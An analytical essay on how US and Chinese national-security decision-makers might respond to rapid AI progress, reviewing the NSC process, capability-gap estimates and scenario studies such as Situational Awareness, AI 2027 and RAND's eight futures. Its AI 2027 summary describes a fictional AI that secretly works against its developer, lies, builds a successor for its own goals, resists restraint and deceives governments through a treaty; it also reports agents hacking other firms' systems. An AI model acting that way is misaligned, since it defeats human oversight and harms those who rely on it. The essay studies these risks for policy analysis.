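# How Governments Would Respond to Rapid Advances in AI: National-Security Decisions and US-China Competition

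## Who decides, what they decide, and what counts as evidence

National-security decisions about how to respond to rapid advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would fall mainly to the United States, whose companies build the most capable AI models, and China, whose companies come next. A government that learns AI is about to become much more powerful has to decide whether to help the companies building it, regulate them, keep the technology from rivals, take over the work, attack a rival's project, or reach an agreement with the other side. Researchers who study how states would choose draw on written scenarios, crisis games, theory, history, and what the two governments have already done.

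### How a decision reaches the president

In the United States, the president makes national-security decisions, and the National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, exists to prepare the options. President Trump set the current procedure on 20 January 2025 in a memorandum, the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). In theory, options move up a hierarchy of committees and decisions come back down, as Harvard's Belfer Center explains in *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*.

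Take an invented case in which the intelligence agencies report that a Chinese laboratory is close to a model far beyond any American one. Officials of assistant-secretary rank from the departments concerned would meet in a Policy Coordination Committee, usually with an NSC staff member in the chair, and work out what each department could do. The seconds-in-command of the departments, meeting as the Deputies Committee, would check the analysis and send the options up. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet secretaries and chaired by the national security advisor, would then debate the options and recommend one. The principals have a consensus only if every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. Failing that, the matter goes to the full council, which the president chairs. The people who know most about the threat have no vote: the director of national intelligence,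 the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend as advisers. On sensitive matters a handful of principals may meet in place of the whole committee. (In China the Communist Party leadership decides, and outsiders see far less of how.)

In practice, much of the lower half of this committee structure is gone. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, counts fewer than 50 policy experts on the NSC staff in June 2025, against 186 at the end of the Biden administration. Principals still meet, she writes, but the regular meetings at assistant-secretary level never resumed. Curlee has a grievance, since the White House removed her from the NSC in April 2025, but the White House officials who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2025) described much the same change and were proud of it. In their example, Trump called for an end to sanctions on Syria, and the secretaries told their deputies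 to carry it out, with no committee involved. The two sides disagree about whether the change was wise. The officials argue that committees slow decisions down and that a president needs them only when his secretaries are bitterly divided. Curlee cites Iran in response. The Joint Chiefs warned that Tehran might close the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States opened its air campaign in February 2026 without a clear plan for that.

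AI would strain this process even if every level of it were in place. Private companies own the most capable systems and employ most of the people who understand them. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), current and former officials and analysts played through an AI crisis at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Many players doubted that the government could analyse a hostile AI without the companies' help. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. The Commerce Department writes the rules on chip exports and houses the federal centre that tests AI models, but Trump's memorandum does not list its secretary among the council's members, so the national security advisor would have to think to invite him.

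In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force for AI policy, separate from the NSC committees. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton will also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton has no vote in the Principals Committee, yet he leads on AI, alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. Trump did not specify in his announcement how the force and the NSC committees would divide the work. A depiction of cabinet members spending an afternoon weighing options carefully prepared by staff is therefore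 closer to the written procedure than to how this administration has worked.

### What they can decide

The mildest option is to support AI development. Trump backs a rapid expansion of data centres, and he gave the new Super Intelligence Force the task of keeping America in the lead. He has mostly resisted regulation. The accord that large AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

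Restriction means controlling who gets the technology, mainly compute and model weights. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, depends on advanced chips, so the United States uses export controls to limit their sale to China. In 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened its rules for data centres that rent computing capacity to Chinese firms, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without asking the developer. Many Chinese companies publish their weights (called "open-weight" models), while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret and sell access. A government can cut off that access too. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's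 newest model at the time, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

A government takeover would go much further than the June ban, which dealt only with who could use a model. The government would direct the staff, weights and compute, whether by law, contract or seizure. A state could also sabotage a rival's project by corrupting the weights, attacking the data centre through its networks or, in the extreme, bombing it. Or it could negotiate with the rival over limits that bind both sides or a danger that both face.

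In the RAND exercise, players who suspected China of a massive cyberattack wanted to prevent Chinese moves around Taiwan, while players who suspected an AI acting on its own wanted China's help in locking down networks. They saw no way to do both at once. Smith and colleagues also doubt that the US government will settle such questions in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents, because the effects of very advanced AI are so large and the form they will take is so uncertain.

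Much of the argument is about systems more advanced than today's, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. In 2025, Smith and colleagues wrote that AGI was still hypothetical and that its definition was contested, with some people requiring human-level performance on every intellectual task and others stressing the ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. The choice of definition affects policy advice. An official who uses the first may expect a large economic shock with some time to adjust, while one who uses the second may expect a rival to soon get too far ahead to catch, and may consider measures that would otherwise look reckless.

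Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since 29 September 2026, the Trump administration has also used the term for AI in general. Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The administration has not yet proposed a federal definition, as Eastern Eye noted in *Trump's AI power move*, so an American official who says "super intelligence" may mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

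Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. AI systems have already acted outside human direction to a limited extent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

### How capable the systems are, and how far China trails

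In the second half of 2026, the frontier systems, the most capable models in existence, could write software, carry out research work and break into computer networks. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on that index. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best public American model (Claude Fable 5.2) scored 65 on another general measure, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while the best Chinese model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) scored 47. The gap is harder to express in months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes only that benchmarks of general capability always show China months behind. Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of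 four to 14, but its data end in December 2025. Barry's more recent *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, with closed models and finds a lag of six to seven months. Tom's Hardware presented this as a gap in general intelligence, but it covers only cyber tasks.

Some measures show a smaller gap between American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October 2026, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But a difference of two or three points between high scores can represent many months of work, and Chinese models tend to do better on published questions than on secret ones. Hindustan Times reported an analysis from the first half of 2026 that found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to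 ten on private ones. In May the federal testing centre, which has a stake in the result, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Because companies release models only every few months, the estimate also depends on whether the analyst rounds the lag up or down to the nearest American release or fits smooth curves, as the pseudonymous scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Most of these estimates fall between four and ten months, but none is a good overall figure for the end of 2026.

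A better estimate of the US lead probably wouldn't settle much in Washington. Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing the race leads people to seize on selective evidence that China is catching up, such as its electricity supply or its pool of engineers, much of which has little bearing on frontier models.

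### What each kind of evidence can establish

A scenario describes a possible future step by step. A good one shows that each step could follow from the one before, given what people know about the technology and about governments, but it cannot show that the whole sequence is likely. Readers often overestimate that likelihood because detail makes a story more convincing, even though it also makes the story less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

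In an exercise, people play decision-makers in a scenario. RAND's format has 10 to 16 participants spend two hours as a Principals Committee or a similar group. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they argue about what to recommend, and then the situation changes, usually for the worse. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of these simulations. Smith and colleagues defend the method for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter, and that seems right. An exercise shows what people with government experience ask first and which facts would change their minds. For instance, the players' choice between confronting China and working with it depended on who they thought had attacked. An exercise can't show how likely a real cabinet is to make a given choice, because the designers chose the crisis and the players don't bear the consequences. Games that people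 play repeatedly have further limits.

A formal model sets out assumptions exactly and derives what follows from them, but readers still have to judge whether the assumptions hold. An argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Qian quotes, amounts to a very small formal model. Suppose that the United States leads China by L months and delays its own progress by d months, while China continues at its old pace. The United States stays ahead as long as d is smaller than L. A six-month delay would lose a four-month lead but leave four months of a ten-month lead. This result depends on the assumption that China's pace stays the same. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it. If the observers are right, an American delay would slow China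 as well, and the lead would last longer than the formula implies. If China responded by speeding up, the lead would disappear sooner.

A historical case shows what a government once did and under what conditions. For example, President Kennedy managed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 through an ad hoc group of the NSC, so Trump is not the first president to handle a grave matter outside the regular committees. How far a precedent applies to AI depends on how many of the original conditions still hold. AI often differs from past cases in that private companies own the technology.

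Only what governments have done establishes facts about their behaviour. For example, it was conjecture that an American administration would bar foreigners from a frontier model until one did so in June 2026. Motives are harder to establish, because officials give the reasons that suit them and keep some decisions secret. The record also covers only AI that already exists. Claims about how a government would respond to AGI have to rely on weaker evidence, such as scenarios and exercises. These claims deserve more trust when officials already respond to current systems in the way the scenario or exercise shows them responding to future ones.

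## Scenarios told as stories: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

The two best-known scenarios of a government facing AGI are *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Both put AGI at around 2027, and in both the White House becomes closely involved in the leading American AI project. *Situational Awareness* expects the government to run that project, while in *AI 2027* the government gets seats on a management committee.

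### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep future AI under human control, and later founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called his 165-page essay a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying, but warned that it relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

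*Situational Awareness* argues that if the trends in AI progress continue, AGI will arrive by about 2027. AGI could do AI research, so superintelligence would soon follow. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and China would still be in the race to get it. A private company could neither manage nor protect something so powerful. The chapter summaries posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) put it this way: "No startup can handle superintelligence." The national-security agencies would therefore step in, and by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government AGI project.

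If Aschenbrenner is wrong about the trends, his argument still leads to a government project, only later. But the argument does depend on superintelligence being decisive, because otherwise Washington could treat AI like any other industry in which China competes. It depends most on his claim that no startup can handle superintelligence. A government that accepted everything else could still leave a company in charge and write security rules into its contract, much as it buys fighter jets from private firms.

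The best support for the claim about startups is the risk of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might set up and secure such a project, warns that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, the laboratories need guards, clearances and closed networks, but not necessarily officials directing the research. The need for funding is an even weaker argument for government control. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of US output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, that is roughly what investors had committed per year to Stargate, a single private data-centre venture.

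The New Atlantis also notes that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, which makes his predictions hard to grade. Dubach graded them in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that by 21 May 2026 most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of its political prescriptions had not been followed. The laboratories had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not spent trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The government had not created the project through the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and export controls had loosened.

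Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would recognize the importance of AI and take charge, but two years later it had done very little of this. He could say that Washington ignored good advice, but that would defend only his recommendations, not this forecast.

### What the White House learns and does in AI 2027

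Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text to make it readable. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each one to speed up work on the next.

China reorganises first. In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, starts to nationalise Chinese AI research and concentrates chips at a secure site beside a nuclear power plant. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leadership decides to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 now, despite the risk of being locked out.

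In AI 2027, officials in Washington get almost everything they know about OpenBrain's AI from the company itself. By January 2027, about 50 of them know what Agent-2 can do: 15 in the White House, ten each at the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the cyber-defence agency, and five at the federal institute that tests AI. OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council in February because the executive branch is the only body that could stop the company, and might find out anyway. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts couldn't stop it because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

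The officials are mainly interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call that premature. A staff member drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who say a takeover would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and he settles for extra security terms in the company's Pentagon contract.

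Those terms come too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2. Using an insider's credentials, Chinese spies copy about 4% of the model from each of some 25 servers and have all of it in under two hours. An AI that monitors network traffic flags the transfer, the company tells the White House, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

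In AI 2027, the president and his advisers see an early version of Agent-3 in May. They agree that AGI is probably imminent but disagree about what it means. They concentrate on security and require everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a clearance within two months. The company uses the occasion to sideline or fire some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people who worry about AI safety. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British AI institute before deployment, but it counts only a public release as deployment, so Britain is not told about Agent-3.

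By August, AI systems are doing most of the research at OpenBrain, and the mood among officials who know about it is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. They tighten chip controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also draw up contingency plans. One would use the DPA to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for DeepCent. The Pentagon plans how it would attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group works on what to do if an AI escapes human control, which most officials consider unlikely. Diplomats sketch an arms-control treaty, but the Americans don't pursue it when China shows interest.

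In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, is working against the company. The team wants to stop using it, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause. The administration has been surprised by AI progress all year and now also fears the company's power, so it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

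This is much less than Aschenbrenner's project, and I think it fits better with how governments usually deal with contractors, because each step changes an existing contract and follows a shock. By October 2027 the president has a share in running the company, though he never had to choose between leaving it free and making it a state project.

### Two endings, one government

The safety researchers then urge the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose the American lead, unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or reached a last-minute treaty.

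In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own goals. In November, China's General Secretary, who is losing the race and now fears the technology, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. The government deploys the new model throughout its agencies and armed forces, and AI eventually kills everyone.

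In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of public pressure and its own fear of the AI. Outside researchers join the project and prove that Agent-4 has been lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and loses its lead as a result. To win the lead back, the president uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Their chief executives agree in return for a place in the merged project. An enlarged committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now controls what becomes a superintelligence.

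If two of the committee's ten members changed sides, one result would become the other. Public anger and fear of Agent-4 are present in both endings, so AI 2027 doesn't identify anything about the government that would make it slow down. That is a fair way to show uncertainty, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know what would sway such a committee.

In other respects the government hardly changes between the endings. In December 2027, after the slowdown, the two countries have AIs of similar ability and China is considering war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but they agree on nothing because neither side wants to appear to give in or trusts the other to comply. Two months later OpenBrain's new AI offers the president three strategies: hold back, race to win, or make a deal. He chooses to race, while American cyberattacks slow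 Chinese progress by 40%. Human diplomats don't reach an agreement on their own in either ending. The slowdown ending has a treaty in July 2028 only because the two countries' superintelligent AIs negotiate it. The race ending's 2029 treaty is also between AIs, and it deceives both governments.

The slowdown ending also depends on a small group with enormous power behaving fairly well. Some members fantasise about taking over the world but hold back, partly out of scruple and partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The safeguards on the group are reasonable, although its own members design them. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, and the threat of whistleblowers helps to keep the 2028 election fair.

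### How the authors built the story, and how it has fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since run many more) and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in AI technology.

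The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. The slowdown ending starts from the same crisis and describes the most likely way for humans to stay in control. A reader who treats the two endings as equally likely is therefore more optimistic than the team was. The team doesn't endorse either ending as a plan, although they do think the committee should vote to slow down.

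AI 2027 presents its forecast as much more reliable up to the end of 2026, where it could extend existing trends, than after that. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Its single most likely date for AGI was 2027, and its median dates were later. A July 2025 change to the forecasting model moved the model's median another year and a half later, and a correction in December fixed an error in one of the graphs.

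A slower pace would change the politics too. If the events of 2027 took five years, the country would hold at least one presidential election and two congressional ones in that time. Courts could hear cases, and Congress could pass laws. The footnote's claim that both are too slow would no longer hold, and a committee of ten would probably not get to decide alone. If the events happened five times faster, they would take about ten weeks, and the administration would probably not have time to set up the committee. The political forecast therefore depends on how fast events move.

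The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the original story's assumption that a single American company dominates. Several were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and the new scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals, each only one month behind. A president who wanted to merge the projects would then have no obvious company to favour, and each rival would have a good argument for being chosen.

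Compared with events up to late 2026, AI 2027 was accurate about the gap between the two countries. It put DeepCent about six months behind, which is within the range of most estimates of the real gap. It was less accurate about what governments would do. In the story, China's leadership pulls its best researchers into one secret project, which is hard to reconcile with many Chinese companies still publishing their models' weights. The story also has the US government doing little in 2026 beyond some quiet Pentagon contracts, but the real administration barred foreigners from a frontier model in June and created a Super Intelligence Force in October.

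Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting record is good, but it too is mostly about technology. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario that, by his team's account, correctly predicted models that reason step by step, the practice of giving models more compute when they answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. Of these, only the export controls were a government decision.

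### Objections

A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, thought governments would do less "waking up" than they do in AI 2027, and that security would be worse. The evidence on the first point is mixed so far. The Trump administration has paid more attention to AI than the government does in the story's version of 2026, but Trump calls the warnings a hoax, and attention to China or jobs does not necessarily lead to attention to loss of control. AI 2027 does allow for some of this, since its officials keep underestimating the technology and leave the possibility of a rogue AI to a small group.

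Worse security would change the plot more. After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain closes most of its fast connections to the outside, and China never gets the weights of a later model. If China could steal Agent-4 as well, DeepCent would not be two months behind, and the main argument for racing would be much weaker. But officials who expected every advance to leak might want to attack the Chinese project sooner.

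Other readers object that the story needs a united and competent state. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* named "the USG acting competently" as one of the assumptions to examine. Unity is the lesser problem, since the story's officials argue constantly and the decisive vote is close. But once they decide, the government carries out the decision well. Most of OpenBrain's staff get their clearances on time, the wiretaps catch the spy, and the president reorganises six large companies in about a month. By mid-2025, the real National Security Council had lost most of the policy staff who would write the president's options memo. In the story's defence, the companies consent to the merger, which would avoid most of the lawsuits, and a large staff would be of limited use because so few officials know the secret.

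Another difficulty with the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily business, including its cybersecurity, and would have strong reasons to stop the committee from restraining it. The ending works if Agent-4 is much better at research than at office politics, or if the committee decides in secret and acts before Agent-4 finds out. Both are possible, but if neither holds, a vote to slow down might come too late to have any effect, and the government's choice in October would matter less than its choices in February and May.

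The last objection is that stories about races help to cause them. An official who reads that China will steal the weights, and that two months may decide everything, could conclude that America should hurry. *AI 2027* states at the start that it is not a recommendation, and it expresses the hope that its events never happen. Its plot also does little to encourage racing, since the race ends in extinction. The objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner, because he wants the government project he predicts and presents the contest with China as one for the free world's survival.

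### Readers in government

Some evidence suggests that these works reached people with power. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then formally recommended one for AGI. The essay may have influenced the commission, but a body that exists to study the Chinese threat might have taken up the older idea without it. The government did not adopt the recommendation.

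Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a podcast about its sequel. He also discussed his worries about AI, and whether the administration expects it to take jobs, with the columnist Ross Douthat on The New York Times' *Interesting Times*. The story reached a senior official, but that is little evidence that it influenced him or that he influenced policy. The administration went on to resist most regulation.

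*AI 2040: Plan A*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities and to verify that both comply, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as what the team thinks should happen, so it does not predict that Washington and Beijing would agree to it.

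## Think-tank scenario studies and the range of state responses

Aschenbrenner described one future, and *AI 2027* described two that share most of their history. Think-tank researchers have more often compared several very different futures and asked what a government would face in each. This makes it easier to see which assumption leads to which decision.

### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI, which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, is possible and will transform the world. They sort futures by how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it. They chose scenarios based on the size of their consequences rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including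 some former policymakers.

| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Whether few or many actors can build AGI depends heavily on cost. If AGI needs enormous amounts of compute, few can build it, but a breakthrough that made training cheap would allow many others to do so. Governments also have some influence, since export controls on chips reduce the number of places where anyone could build AGI.

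In "Cold War 2", AGI stays expensive, so only large companies and states can afford it. The United States and China each try to keep research and chips from the other, and both fail. They end up with roughly equivalent AGI, because neither feels it can let the other get ahead. They compete to lock other countries into their own systems, and their automated drones, submarines and cyber weapons make an accidental clash around Taiwan or in the South China Sea more likely. The rivalry leaves them few opportunities to cooperate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AGI development and unofficial talks between experts could reduce the danger.

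"Cold War 2" is in the row for futures that empower American adversaries, although neither the United States nor China wins. The United States starts ahead, so parity is a loss for it. An official in Beijing or a third country might call the same world a balance of power.

In "The New '90s", American companies reach AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so Washington decides to control development directly instead of letting the technology spread. Everyone else is more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it. The United States decides who gets access and has the kind of dominance it had after the Soviet Union collapsed.

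"The New '90s" is most useful when compared with "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", in which AI helps defenders as much as attackers and Washington allows American and allied companies to deploy AGI widely. The government's decision to take control in the first scenario therefore depends largely on whether AI favours attack, which officials could monitor long before AGI arrives. The assumed foreign lag of more than a year has much weaker support. Pavel and colleagues suggest it could result from export controls, better security at American laboratories, or a failure to find other technical methods, but they do not choose among these causes. It would also be longer than most current estimates of China's lag.

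"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both sign but cheat. Monitoring is patchy, so each looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as an unexplained scientific breakthrough or a jump in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma because each country would rather cheat whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. This future is labelled "halted", but the treaty only slows the two projects down. Even this slowdown requires the accident to happen early and AGI to remain expensive, because monitors couldn't watch thousands of small developers.

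Pavel and colleagues present centralisation as crucial in determining who gains. Their grid doesn't establish this, since all four outcomes appear in both the centralised and decentralised columns. Outcomes within each column differ because of other assumptions: whether AI favours attack, how much it costs, whether people can control it, and what kind of government it suits. China wins in "Authoritarian Advantage" because AGI favours authoritarian states, which is close to assuming the result. Pavel and colleagues do warn that the scenarios are not predictions and that their interviews, mostly with AI experts, may have tilted the study towards technical questions. They give little attention to politics inside governments. None of their scenarios depends, as AI 2027 does, on a close vote in a joint committee of company leaders and officials.

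### From having AGI to having power

Several of RAND's scenarios move quickly from a country having AGI to its becoming more powerful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concentrates on that step. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House official, led the study. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* misread this assumption as a claim that AGI is inevitable.

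CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which either country could gain or lose power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend
- the political effects that follow from all this, at home and abroad

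The last two could leave a country that builds AGI worse off. RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" gives an example of political damage, in which automation puts many Americans out of work, disinformation destroys their trust in institutions, and the United States withdraws from the world to deal with its own unrest.

Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make the state that owns it dominant. The state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them at a better price than the alternatives. If an AGI can write an intelligence assessment for $5,000 in computing costs, and a human analyst can write an equally good one for $1,000, the state has no reason to use the AGI for that job. Stokes thinks that in some cases a state might fail to turn AGI into power at all. Pavel and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own scenarios, which is that a country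 close behind the leader might get most of the benefits.

The strongest reply is that AGI, unlike earlier technologies, could work out how to apply itself. It could design cheaper chips, plan factories and write the software an army needs, which would shorten the delay Stokes describes. Some delay would remain because factories take time to build and armies take time to retrain. The country in second place might have years to catch up or only weeks, depending on how long that delay is.

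### Choices before and after AGI

CNAS divides the future into four phases, and some of its recommendations apply more to one phase than to others. While the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, Washington has to decide how much to bet on AGI and how much on AI that is useful sooner. It also has to keep American technology and money from helping China, and track chips, other inputs and model performance well enough to notice that AGI is close.

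When one state is close to building AGI, its rival has to decide whether to try to stop it. Stokes wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene against China. The options include diplomacy, espionage, sabotage, cyberattacks, and missiles and bombs. According to TechRadar, he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, while bombing would carry the greatest risk of escalation.

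If China has AGI and the United States doesn't, Washington could still attack the systems or copy them. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology. Stokes admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to steal technological secrets, so they would have to start preparing well in advance. If the United States is the one with AGI, it must protect the system from being attacked or copied while putting it to use.

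Once both states have AGI, they compete over how well they use it and over whose systems other countries adopt. CNAS wants the United States to offer alternatives that are compatible with democracy and leave other governments free to make their own choices. The two states would also need to coordinate on dangers such as loss of control, which is one reason Stokes recommends opening diplomatic channels early.

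A president might not know which phase he was in. CNAS accepts that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or undetected. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". An attack meant to stop China just before it reached AGI could therefore come after China had AGI and could use it to retaliate, or years before China would have built it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some experts at a September 2025 forum proposed the more practical test of whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. Intelligence agencies could look for each of these abilities separately, without having to agree on what counts as AGI.

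The military options are hard to reconcile with Stokes's argument about power. If AGI produces power slowly, and sometimes not at all, then bombing China's data centres would risk war between two nuclear-armed states to prevent a gain that might never come. The case for an attack is strongest if the first state to reach AGI becomes unbeatable within weeks, and Stokes doubts that this would happen automatically. He could answer that nobody can be sure, and that a government should understand its options before it needs them. That is a reasonable defence of holding an exercise but gives little support to a strike.

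Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think that an all-out AI race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. This is meant to deter conflict without disrupting American progress, since a country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand.

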